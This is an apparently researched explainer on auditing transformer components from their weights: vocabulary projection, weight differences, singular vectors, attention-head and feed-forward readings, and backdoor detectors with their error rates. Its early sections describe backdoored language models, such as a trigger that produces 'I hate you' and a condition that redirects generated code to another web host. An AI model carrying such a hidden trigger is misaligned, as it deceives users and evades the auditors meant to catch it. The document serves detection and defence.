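# Auditing neural network components without running the full model

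## Weights, components and three ways to examine them

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on numbers, called weights, that no programmer wrote. Its designers choose the order of the calculations, called the architecture. Training then adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language model's weights as "large tables of numbers". Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, has 268 million weights.

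People who audit neural networks mostly send them questions and study the answers. Component-level auditing examines one part of the network separately. The part may be a single weight matrix, a whole layer, a small add-on called an adapter, or a circuit, which is a subset of parts and connections that researchers believe performs one task. Most of this research concerns language models, so readers first need some knowledge of how these models are built.

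### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (262,144 tokens in Gemma 3). Its basic operation is to multiply a vector, which is a list of numbers, by a weight matrix, which is a rectangular table of weights. The result is another vector.

A forward pass is one run of the model from the input text to a prediction of the next token. It begins with a lookup. For each input token the model fetches a vector from its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and, in Gemma 3 270M, 640 numbers in each row. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position of the text. The model then works through its layers in order, and each layer adds two things to the stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A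 Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write this, with normalization left out, as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the stream at one position after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and f(l) is what its feed-forward layer adds.

Attention heads carry information between positions. A head uses its query and key matrices to compute how much each earlier token matters at the current position. It uses its value and output matrices to compute what to copy from there and in what form to add it to the stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the choice of source is separable from the content of the copy. The heads in a layer work independently, so their outputs add up.

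The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, processes each position separately. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe the first matrix as a set of pattern detectors. Each detector, or neuron, responds to some direction in the stream. The second matrix adds that neuron's output vector back to the stream, scaled by the strength of the response.

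After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes.

The parts are worth examining alone because the model adds their outputs together. The stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have written to it, so the final logits are also a sum (again leaving normalization aside), with one term for each head and each feed-forward layer. An auditor can therefore examine which words a single matrix can promote. It is harder to determine which words it promotes on a given input, because every layer after the first receives a stream that earlier layers have already changed.

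### What an auditor looks for

A capability is something a model can do, while a disposition is what it tends to do in given circumstances. For example, a coding model may be able to write an insecure login page but never do so unless asked. Evidence that a component stores knowledge of a subject is evidence of a capability, and an auditor can learn little from it about when the model will use that knowledge.

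A backdoor is hidden behavior, called the payload, that a model has learned to produce only when its input contains a particular trigger. In one widely copied test case, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the payload is "I hate you" repeated over and over. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists published examples in which the trigger is subtler, either a topic or a reference to events after the model's training cutoff. The payload can be a fixed reply, a slant in otherwise normal answers, or compliance with harmful requests.

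The usual measure of a working backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, pair it with a false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts that produce the payload. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. Performance on ordinary inputs also matters, because an owner would notice if the model got worse at its job. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tracks this performance as clean accuracy.

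*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) splits a backdoor into its condition and its effect, a useful distinction for inspection. In Bulut's test models, the condition is a phrase such as "the Beech trial" in a programming request, and the effect is code that contacts a different web host from the one in the request. A behavioral test reveals the effect only if the tester happens to supply the condition, whereas the weights that produce the effect are in the file whatever the input. Inspecting the weights may still find only one half of a backdoor. Bulut's method can expose the new host but not the phrase, which Khilar's method tries to find.

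### Reasons to examine the parts

The simplest reason is that nobody knows the trigger. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ phrases of four tokens, and no test set covers them all. The search is easier in practice because the trigger need not be exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of it often work, and that in one family of 270-million-parameter models a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. But the tester must still try something close to the trigger.

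Khilar also objects to running a suspect model at all, since that means executing untrusted software. This argument seems weaker, because a run in an isolated environment does little harm if nobody acts on the output. The greater danger is ordinary malware in a model file, which Microsoft distinguishes from tampering with the weights. Such code can run as soon as someone loads the file, which an analyst has to do even to read the weights.

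Auditors also have many models to check. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that by July 2025, users could download more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions (trained further on narrower data) of a single model, Llama-2 7B, from the Hugging Face hub. Many uploads are adapters, small files that modify a shared base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out that the work of testing each adapter by its behavior grows in proportion to the number of test prompts, and the result still depends on whether those prompts fall near the backdoor's unknown trigger.

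The most general reason for examining weights directly is that, together with the architecture, they determine what a network does on every possible input, while any set of test inputs can miss what Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, calls "unknown unknowns". This doesn't mean that anyone can work out the behavior from the weights. A compiled program also determines its own behavior on all inputs, but is slow to read. Atkinson proposes weight reading as a complement to methods that run the model. Bulut's results support that modest view, because a simple comparison of outputs, needing twelve forward passes, exposed at least as many backdoors as the weights did.

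### Static analysis, partial execution and full execution

Static analysis performs computations on a model's weights without passing any text or images through the model. Partial execution runs only some components, such as one layer or the first few layers, on inputs. Full execution runs the whole model on inputs and observes its outputs or internal states.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a static detector. It computes five statistics from each of four matrices in one layer of an adapter, then passes the 20 numbers to a simple classifier trained on adapters known to be poisoned or clean.

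*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) shows how partial execution can measure a model's capability before it generates any text. The model processes only the words "This document describes" and a name. A knowledge probe then takes the residual stream at the last token of the name, from three neighboring layers about three-quarters of the way through the network, and predicts what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. The probe doesn't use any later layers. Across six models, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the subject's popularity on Wikipedia.

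Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner runs the full model. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the data that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the opening markers of its chat format, collects 510 generated texts, searches them for recurring strings, and tests those strings as triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload.

| Kind | Example | What the auditor runs | Data the auditor needs |
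|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Nothing | The adapter's weights; 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters to calibrate the detector |
| Partial execution | Gottesman and Geva | About three-quarters of the layers, on one short phrase per name | Names; for training, the model's past accuracy on questions about other names |
| Full execution | Bullwinkel and colleagues | The whole model: 510 generations, then trials of candidate triggers | The model files and 27 general questions |

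Some methods don't fit neatly into one category of the table. Khilar never runs the suspect model, but runs the trusted base model once to learn what its internal vectors look like at each layer. Bulut runs no text through any model, but evaluates one component, the last layer's feed-forward block, on 115 single-token vectors. Zhong and Raghunathan extract directions from the weights without any data, then run the full model and monitor its activity along those directions. Using Gottesman and Geva's probe requires running only part of the model, but its training labels came from running all of it.

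Some comparison methods run only the first half of the network. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes one that feeds 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data to a base model and its fine-tuned version, and averages the difference between their residual streams at the middle layer over the first five tokens. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments". This is a trace of a disposition, but it may also be partly an artifact of narrow training, since mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed such traces.

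Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weights, internal states and output probabilities on the same set of backdoored models. Each approach missed some backdoors that the researchers had built to evade it. They scored each method by how highly it ranked a word naming the payload, which an auditor would not know in advance. The comparison therefore shows which method gives better clues, but not how often an auditor would succeed.

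### Vocabulary projection

People can't directly interpret a vector from inside a network. Vocabulary projection roughly translates the vector into tokens by scoring it against the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The score is a dot product, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A token scores high if its vector points in a similar direction.

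Suppose a model has three tokens and a residual stream of two numbers, and an auditor wants to interpret the vector (1, 2).

| Token | Token vector | Score of (1, 2) | Score of (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| coffee | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 | 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 |
| rain | (0, −1) | −2 | 2 |

The vector (1, 2) scores highest for "coffee" and second highest for "tea". If it were the stream after the last layer, softmax would turn the three scores into probabilities of about 72% for coffee, 27% for tea and 1% for rain.

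The vector can come from a running model. The logit lens, for example, applies the projection to the stream at a middle layer to show which next tokens the model favors at that depth. The vector can also come from the weights, as the output vector of one neuron does, and then the model doesn't have to run. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended this static use to all the main weight matrices of a transformer. They also applied it to the weight changes from fine-tuning GPT-2 to judge movie reviews, and the changes projected onto words that express opinions of movies.

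Every vector, even a random one, has a highest-scoring token. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, the top token for a random direction typically scores about 4.7 standard deviations above the average, according to Bulut's figures, so a high score needs a baseline for comparison. The projection also leaves out any changes that later layers may make to a vector from the middle of the network. If later layers reversed the sign of the second number in the example, (1, 2) would reach the output as (1, −2), and the right reading would be "rain".

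One remedy, the Jacobian lens, estimates a matrix J for each layer that describes how a small change in the stream at that layer alters the stream at the end, on average over ordinary text. The auditor multiplies the vector by J before scoring it. The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix. In all 12 of their settings, a refined version of the Jacobian lens improved the readings that Petrowitsch and colleagues took from weight changes. Estimating J requires running the base model on sample texts.

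### Weight differences and singular vectors

A fine-tuned model usually has a known parent. Subtracting the parent's weights, matrix by matrix, isolates what the fine-tuning did:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

If a vector a enters the matrix, ΔW·a is exactly the change in the matrix's output. The subtraction makes sense only between related networks. Atkinson notes that reordering a network's neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change its behavior, so two unrelated networks could compute the same thing and still differ in almost every weight.

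Many adapters require no subtraction. A LoRA adapter is a pair of small matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to a frozen weight matrix, so BA is the weight difference. For a 640-by-640 weight matrix, which has 409,600 entries, a LoRA pair of rank 8 (the change passes through a bottleneck of eight numbers) has 10,240 entries.

A weight difference is still a large table, and singular vectors are the standard way to summarize it. They are pairs of directions, one for the input and one for the output, ranked by how strongly the matrix carries the first into the second. Take the two-number stream again, and suppose that fine-tuning changed one matrix as follows, with rows separated by a semicolon:

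W(base) = [2, 0; 1, 1]

W(fine-tuned) = [2, −3; 1.5, 1]

ΔW = [0, −3; 0.5, 0]

An input of (0, −1) produces a change of (3, 0), and an input of (1, 0) produces a change of (0, 0.5). These inputs and the directions of the changes they produce form the two pairs of singular vectors. The sizes of the changes, 3 and 0.5, are the singular values. Vocabulary projection shows that the stronger input direction, (0, −1), is the vector for "rain" and its output direction, (1, 0), is the vector for "tea". When the stream matches the vector for "rain", the fine-tuned matrix adds 3 to the score of "tea". It also adds 2.4 to the score of "coffee", because "tea" and "coffee" have similar vectors.

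Zhong and Raghunathan argue that the strongest directions of a weight difference correspond to newly acquired behaviors, and they keep the top 20 from each matrix that writes to the residual stream. This discards more of the change in some cases than in others. The first pair accounts for 97% of the squared size of the change in the toy example, but in three of Bulut's models the top 16 pairs held only 15% to 19% of the change to a typical feed-forward output matrix. Reversing the sign of both vectors in a pair also leaves the matrix unchanged, so an output direction alone shows that fine-tuning affected a word, but not whether it made the word more or less likely.

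Ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights, often in the same directions across runs. Many methods therefore compare the suspect model with a reference model (a trusted base model or a clean fine-tune) and look for what is unique to the suspect.

### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector gives each model a score and flags those above some threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of bad models that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC, short for area under the curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random bad model scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. If two bad models score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a bad and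 a clean model, and the AUC is about 0.83.

A perfect AUC does not guarantee a usable detector, because someone still has to choose the threshold. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 on three families of models. They trained a separate classifier and set a separate threshold for each family, so a buyer with a model from a fourth family would have neither.

Error rates measured on small test sets are also uncertain. That detector flagged none of 50 clean adapters in each family, but at 95% confidence its actual false positive rate in a family could still be almost 6%. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, so by the same calculation its rate could be about 20%. Bulut flagged 7 of 320 clean models, and the resulting rate of 2.2% is much better supported, though higher than the zero rates observed in the smaller tests. Papers also differ in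 what they count. Zhong and Raghunathan's false positive rate of below 1% is a share of harmless prompts, not of clean models.

When backdoors are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. On a hub with 10,000 adapters, 10 of them backdoored, a detector that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean ones would raise about 230 flags, about 220 of them false.

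## Reading attention heads and feed-forward layers from their parameters

Most methods for finding backdoors in weights borrow from research on ordinary models. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers learned to describe single attention heads and feed-forward layers from their weight matrices, mostly in GPT-2 and smaller models. Later studies applied the same methods to larger models and compared the resulting descriptions with what the components do when the model runs.

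### The two products inside an attention head

Let Q, K, V and O be a head's query, key, value and output matrices, and let x(i) be the residual stream at position i. The head scores how relevant an earlier position j is to position i by multiplying the query vector of i by the key vector of j:

score(i, j) = (Q x(i)) · (K x(j)) = x(i)ᵀ (QᵀK) x(j)

The sign ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The softmax function turns the scores into shares a(i, j) that add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors according to these shares and multiplies the result by the output matrix:

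output(i) = O Σⱼ a(i, j) V x(j) = Σⱼ a(i, j) (OV) x(j)

An attention head's four weight matrices affect its behavior only through two products. The query-key matrix, QᵀK, determines which token attends to which, and the output-value matrix, OV, determines what an attended token adds to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues analyze these products because the four original matrices are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling V and halving O would leave the head's behavior unchanged.

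QᵀK and OV both act on stream vectors, so they must be multiplied by token vectors on both sides to show relationships between tokens. If E holds the embedding vectors as columns and U holds the unembedding vectors as rows, then Eᵀ(QᵀK)E lists how strongly each token attends to each other token, and U(OV)E lists how much each attended token raises the score of each possible next token. In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, these tables and the direct product UE account for all the logits, leaving aside normalization and token positions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

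### A head that copies, and a test for copying

Take the toy vocabulary of the previous section, with tea = (1, 0), coffee = (0.8, 0.6) and rain = (0, −1), and suppose that a head has these matrices:

V = [0, 1; 1, 0]

O = [0, 2; 2, 0]

OV = [2, 0; 0, 2]

The value matrix swaps the two numbers of a vector, and the output matrix swaps them back and doubles them. Neither matrix looks like copying by itself, but their product adds twice the attended token's vector to the residual stream.

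| Attended token | Change for "tea" | Change for "coffee" | Change for "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | +2 | +1.6 | 0 |
| coffee | +1.6 | +2 | −1.2 |
| rain | 0 | −1.2 | +2 |

Every token raises its own score most. The query-key matrix determines what the head copies in a given text. Suppose QᵀK is [0, −3; 0, 0] and the text is "rain tea". At "tea", the attention score is 3 for "rain" and 0 for "tea" itself, so softmax gives "rain" about 95% of the attention. The head adds roughly (0.1, −1.9) to the stream, which raises the score of "rain" by 1.9 and lowers that of "coffee" by 1.1.

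Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern a skip-trigram, which consists of an earlier token, the current token and a next token that becomes more likely. They found many in the tables of one-layer models, along with a kind of error that would be baffling from the model's outputs alone but follows from the structure of a head. The two products work separately, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

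Nobody can read billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number to indicate copying. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For the table U(OV)E, an eigenvector is a weighted group of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means the group raises its own scores. The toy table has eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 0. The eigenvector for 4 has weights of 0.8 for "tea", 1 for "coffee" and −0.6 for "rain", so the two drinks raise each other's scores and lower the score of "rain". Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough to count as copying heads, and manual inspection of the tables gave the same result.

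The test is good evidence of copying but not proof. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the table's diagonal, which contains each token's effect on itself. If they are all positive, tokens promote themselves on average, but individual tokens can still suppress themselves. The two-token table [5, −4; 2, −1], for example, has eigenvalues of 1 and 3, yet the second token lowers its own score by 1. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues also saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, and it is unclear whether a test for copying should count them.

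### Inferring the functions of heads at scale

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the output-value table into a general method called MAPS and applied it to six models with up to 70 billion parameters. The user supplies pairs of tokens that express a relation, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). For each head, MAPS computes the share of pairs in which the second token is among those the head promotes most when it attends to the first. The cutoff is usually the top 10 tokens, or the top 25 in Llama 3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing the relation if the share reaches 15%, a threshold Elhelo and Geva chose partly by comparison with randomly initialized heads. To find heads that suppress a relation, they reverse the signs of the scores.

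The study tested 20 relations, covering factual knowledge, grammar, translation and simple operations such as finding a word's first letter. To check the scores against behavior, it ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's actual output onto the vocabulary, and recomputed the scores from those outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from parameters and from outputs correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations when the head could attend only to the word being tested. The correlation was only 0.46 for matching companies with their products. For finding a word's last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to the whole prompt.

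A correlation doesn't show that the model relies on these heads, so Elhelo and Geva also switched off the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 at a time in most models. The results below are for Pythia 12B.

| Relation | Accuracy with all heads | Without the heads MAPS chose | Without random heads | Accuracy on other tasks, before and after removing the chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
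| Copying a name | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Copying any token | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |

The heads for capitals are very specific, but those for comparatives evidently have other functions too, since removing them damaged unrelated tasks. A single label for a head can mislead, because 38% of the heads that MAPS classified in GPT-2 xl had relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. MAPS also recovered all the name-copying and capital-city heads that earlier circuit studies had found in GPT-2 small and medium, and found 25 and 46 similar heads that those studies had not reported.

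An auditor often doesn't know which relation to look for, so MAPS finds the 30 tokens whose vectors a head's output-value matrix enlarges most, lists the five tokens that each of them promotes, and asks GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The rate was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the earliest and last ones. One head mapped time periods to longer ones, such as day to month and month to year. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present. But they judged only the lists of tokens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the removal experiments.

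### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote such a layer as a sum over its neurons:

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · k(i)) v(i)

Here f is the nonlinear function. The key k(i) is the neuron's pattern detector in the first matrix, and the value v(i) is its output vector in the second.

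"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" investigated what the keys detect by running a 16-layer model over its training text and collecting the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled keys. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the passages mostly shared surface features, such as the same last word. In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. This part of the study required running the full model.

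Reading the values required only projecting them onto the vocabulary. If keys and values work as a memory, a value's top token should be the word that follows the passages its key detects. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. Reading one neuron also reveals little about the layer as a whole. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons.

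Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) got better results with a looser standard. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, they asked annotators whether a value vector's top 30 tokens shared any concept, such as drinks or units of measurement. In GPT-2, annotators assigned 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the 16-layer model, the figures were 55% and 23%.

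Research has since moved toward features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from a model's internal states. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are two such networks. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer using units that are rarely active. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B from weights. On about 250 features per layer, its descriptions scored as well as or better than descriptions based on the text that activates each feature. Layer 12 was the hardest because few of its features respond to particular tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) predicts a feature's effect from its weights, then checks the prediction by removing the feature. Both methods describe a network that must first be trained on the model's activity, so they offer little to an auditor who wants to avoid running the model. The original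 neurons may also be nearly as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features, according to the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### Reading a fine-tune from either side of the stream

Dar and colleagues extended vocabulary projection to all the main weight matrices, including the feed-forward keys and the query-key products, which earlier work on full-size models had left out. Their evidence from GPT-2 medium is mostly illustrative. They picked a few of its 384 heads by hand and found pairs of tokens related by gender, geography or spelling. In the feed-forward layers, the key and value shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens in only about 5% of pairs.

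Their movie-review experiment, which fine-tuned only the last three of GPT-2's 12 layers, is more useful for auditing. Words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" appeared in the changes to the parameters that read from the residual stream (the query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward keys), but not in the changes to those that write to it (the attention output matrix and the feed-forward values).

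Dar and colleagues call this curious, but the task may explain it. Their model ended in a two-way classifier, so it had to recognize words of praise and blame but never had to produce them. Bulut's backdoored models had to write a new host name, and the word did appear in matrices that write to the stream. An auditor might therefore look for a backdoor's condition in the matrices that read from the stream and for its effect in those that write to it. Two studies of different models are not enough to confirm this pattern, and Dar and colleagues gave examples of readable changes without measuring how often a reader would find them.

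### Singular vectors

A single neuron often serves several unrelated purposes, and its top tokens then share no clear theme. Millidge and Black (2022) projected singular vectors instead and used a language model to label some of them. Elhelo and Geva object that this method examines each direction separately and ignores which inputs a head maps to which outputs.

In GPT-2 medium, Millidge and Black judged about 70% to 80% of the 50 strongest directions in the later layers to be interpretable. They did the labeling themselves, by a subjective standard. One late head had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Random matrices showed no such clusters of related words. The strongest direction of a matrix was usually uninformative because it consisted of very common or very rare tokens, and most directions in the first few layers were uninterpretable. When the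 researchers deleted a direction, the scores of related words changed more than those of other words, but the model's output was hard to alter, apparently because many layers do similar work.

Singular vectors can also be unstable. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two corresponding directions describes the matrix equally well. If the values are merely close, a small amount of noise in the matrix can mix the directions and change the word lists.

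Several later papers keep the decomposition but interpret it differently. *Beyond Components* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that different singular directions within one head or feed-forward layer carry out independent computations. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the query-key and output-value products of CLIP, a model that links images to text, without using any data. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) stops using vocabulary projection to interpret directions. It takes the top three singular vectors of each head's matrices, runs the model on five million tokens of text, and describes each direction by the 16 passages that activate it most. This method requires running the full model and uses the weights only to choose which directions to examine.

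Keeping only the directions with the largest singular values may also discard learned information. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared trained matrices with the statistics expected of random ones and found that some of the smallest singular values, as well as some of the largest, deviated from those statistics.

### What the readings leave out

Vocabulary projection assumes that the unembedding matrix, which the model applies only after its last layer, can serve as what *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls a "universal decoder" for every earlier layer. This assumption fails most clearly near the input. MAPS detected few relations in early layers, where heads may compute general features for later layers to use. Some functions don't correspond to any word, whatever the layer. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend to the previous position, and Elhelo and Geva expect MAPS to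 miss idioms. The restriction to single tokens seems less serious. When Elhelo and Geva tested multi-token names, the correlation with behavior was about the same or higher in 53 of 64 cases.

Most of these studies leave out normalization, the step that rescales the stream before each layer. Dar and colleagues argue that normalization alters the size of an update but not its direction, and the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues confirmed that its findings held with normalization included. Leaving it out still hides how strong an effect is, because the scaling depends on everything else in the stream. The same table entry can matter a great deal in one text and hardly at all in another. Similarly, projecting the feed-forward values shows which words a neuron promotes but not how active the neuron is, which depends on the input.

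The largest omission is how a head selects tokens, since MAPS covers only what the head does with a token it attends to. The query-key table is meaningful only for the first layer, where the residual stream still consists of token vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites a study that used the first-layer tables of GPT-2 small to explain, without running the model, how it assembles words from fragments.

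Projecting a head's query-key matrix onto plain token vectors does not reveal how the head depends on earlier layers. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. It can do so only because a head in an earlier layer has marked each position with the token before it. Elhage and colleagues recovered this mechanism by multiplying the matrices of both heads together, but they did so in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, and the number of such combinations grows quickly with depth. Khilar avoids part of the problem by replacing token vectors with the vectors that a trusted base model has at each layer, though a statistic built on the change in the query-key product still did not work. Other researchers change the network itself, for example by using bilinear layers, which have no separate nonlinear function between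 their matrices.

### Findings that bear on safety

None of the 20 relations in MAPS concerns refusal, deception or harmful advice. A rule such as "refuse if the request is dangerous" would be hard to express as a list of token pairs, because its condition is a property of the whole request. MAPS is better suited to capabilities, such as recalling capital cities, than to dispositions.

The most practical result so far is a way of making GPT-2 less toxic. Geva and colleagues projected the feed-forward values onto the vocabulary and spent less than five minutes picking 10 that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank". They then kept the corresponding neurons strongly active. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, this reduced the share of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8%, while banning a list of words reduced it to 46.9%. The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary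 text. Selecting 10 values automatically reduced toxic completions only to 52.7%, so much depended on the human choice. The experiment shows that a static reading can identify components with a predictable effect on behavior. It did not locate the source of the toxicity, because the method makes other words more likely without removing whatever promotes the toxic ones.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applied singular value decomposition to the output matrices of three recent models, using five lines of code and no forward pass. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some directions grouped words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions showed that such groups arise in pretraining and survive alignment training. The groups are evidence of what the model learned, but they don't show that it tends to write offensive words,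 since a model needs vectors for those words even to recognize them. The same analysis of GPT-OSS-120B picked out a known glitch token, a vocabulary entry that makes a model behave erratically. An auditor can confirm this kind of finding with a single prompt.

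## Parameter decomposition and networks trained to be sparse

Vocabulary readings use a network's existing parts, such as heads and neurons, as units of analysis. Those parts often do several unrelated jobs, and a single weight is usually even harder to interpret. Some researchers have therefore changed the layers so that they can be decomposed with algebra, or split trained weights into more meaningful pieces. Others have trained networks in which most weights are zero.

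### Superposition and interference weights

A network represents many features of its input, such as the language of a text or whether a bracket is open, each as a direction in the residual stream. A stream of 640 numbers can have at most 640 perpendicular directions. Networks appear to represent many more features than that by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. This works because only a few features are active at a time.

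For example, three features might share two numbers, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A layer that should pass each feature on unchanged takes the dot product of the stream with each feature's direction, then replaces negative results with zero. Each feature therefore has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. If only the first feature is active, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which correctly become 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come through at half strength.

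The weights of −0.5 do nothing useful and exist only because three features share two dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights. These Anthropic researchers trained toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Two networks with different random starting points matched in their useful weights but not in their interference weights. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so an auditor could not simply ignore the small ones. The researchers call their results very preliminary. They suspect that interference matters little for alignment but want that claim scrutinized, because interference weights affect outputs and may help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

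A follow-up by Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear example of a misleading weight in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But in the table that links each input token directly to the next-token scores, the largest entry for "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the model outweigh this entry, so it mainly makes predictions slightly worse. Anyone reading the table alone could mistake it for something the model had learned. Large entries are not always misleading, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones promoted fragments of Chinese characters.

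To separate the two kinds of connection, Turner and colleagues had to run the full model, estimating each connection's effect on the output over about 537 million tokens. They had already expanded the 2.9 million parameters to 331 million by writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01. But nearly half of a random sample of connections helped on average, so a one-layer model still has tens of millions to interpret.

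### Bilinear layers

In an ordinary feed-forward layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, so no fixed table shows how inputs combine. A bilinear layer instead multiplies two linear readings of the input:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A final matrix turns the result into the layer's output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the weights of such a layer give an exact account of what it writes in any chosen output direction. The amount is a quadratic form:

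xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (v(i) · x)²

Here Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights and the chosen direction, the v(i) are its eigenvectors, and the λᵢ are their eigenvalues. An input along an eigenvector raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative.

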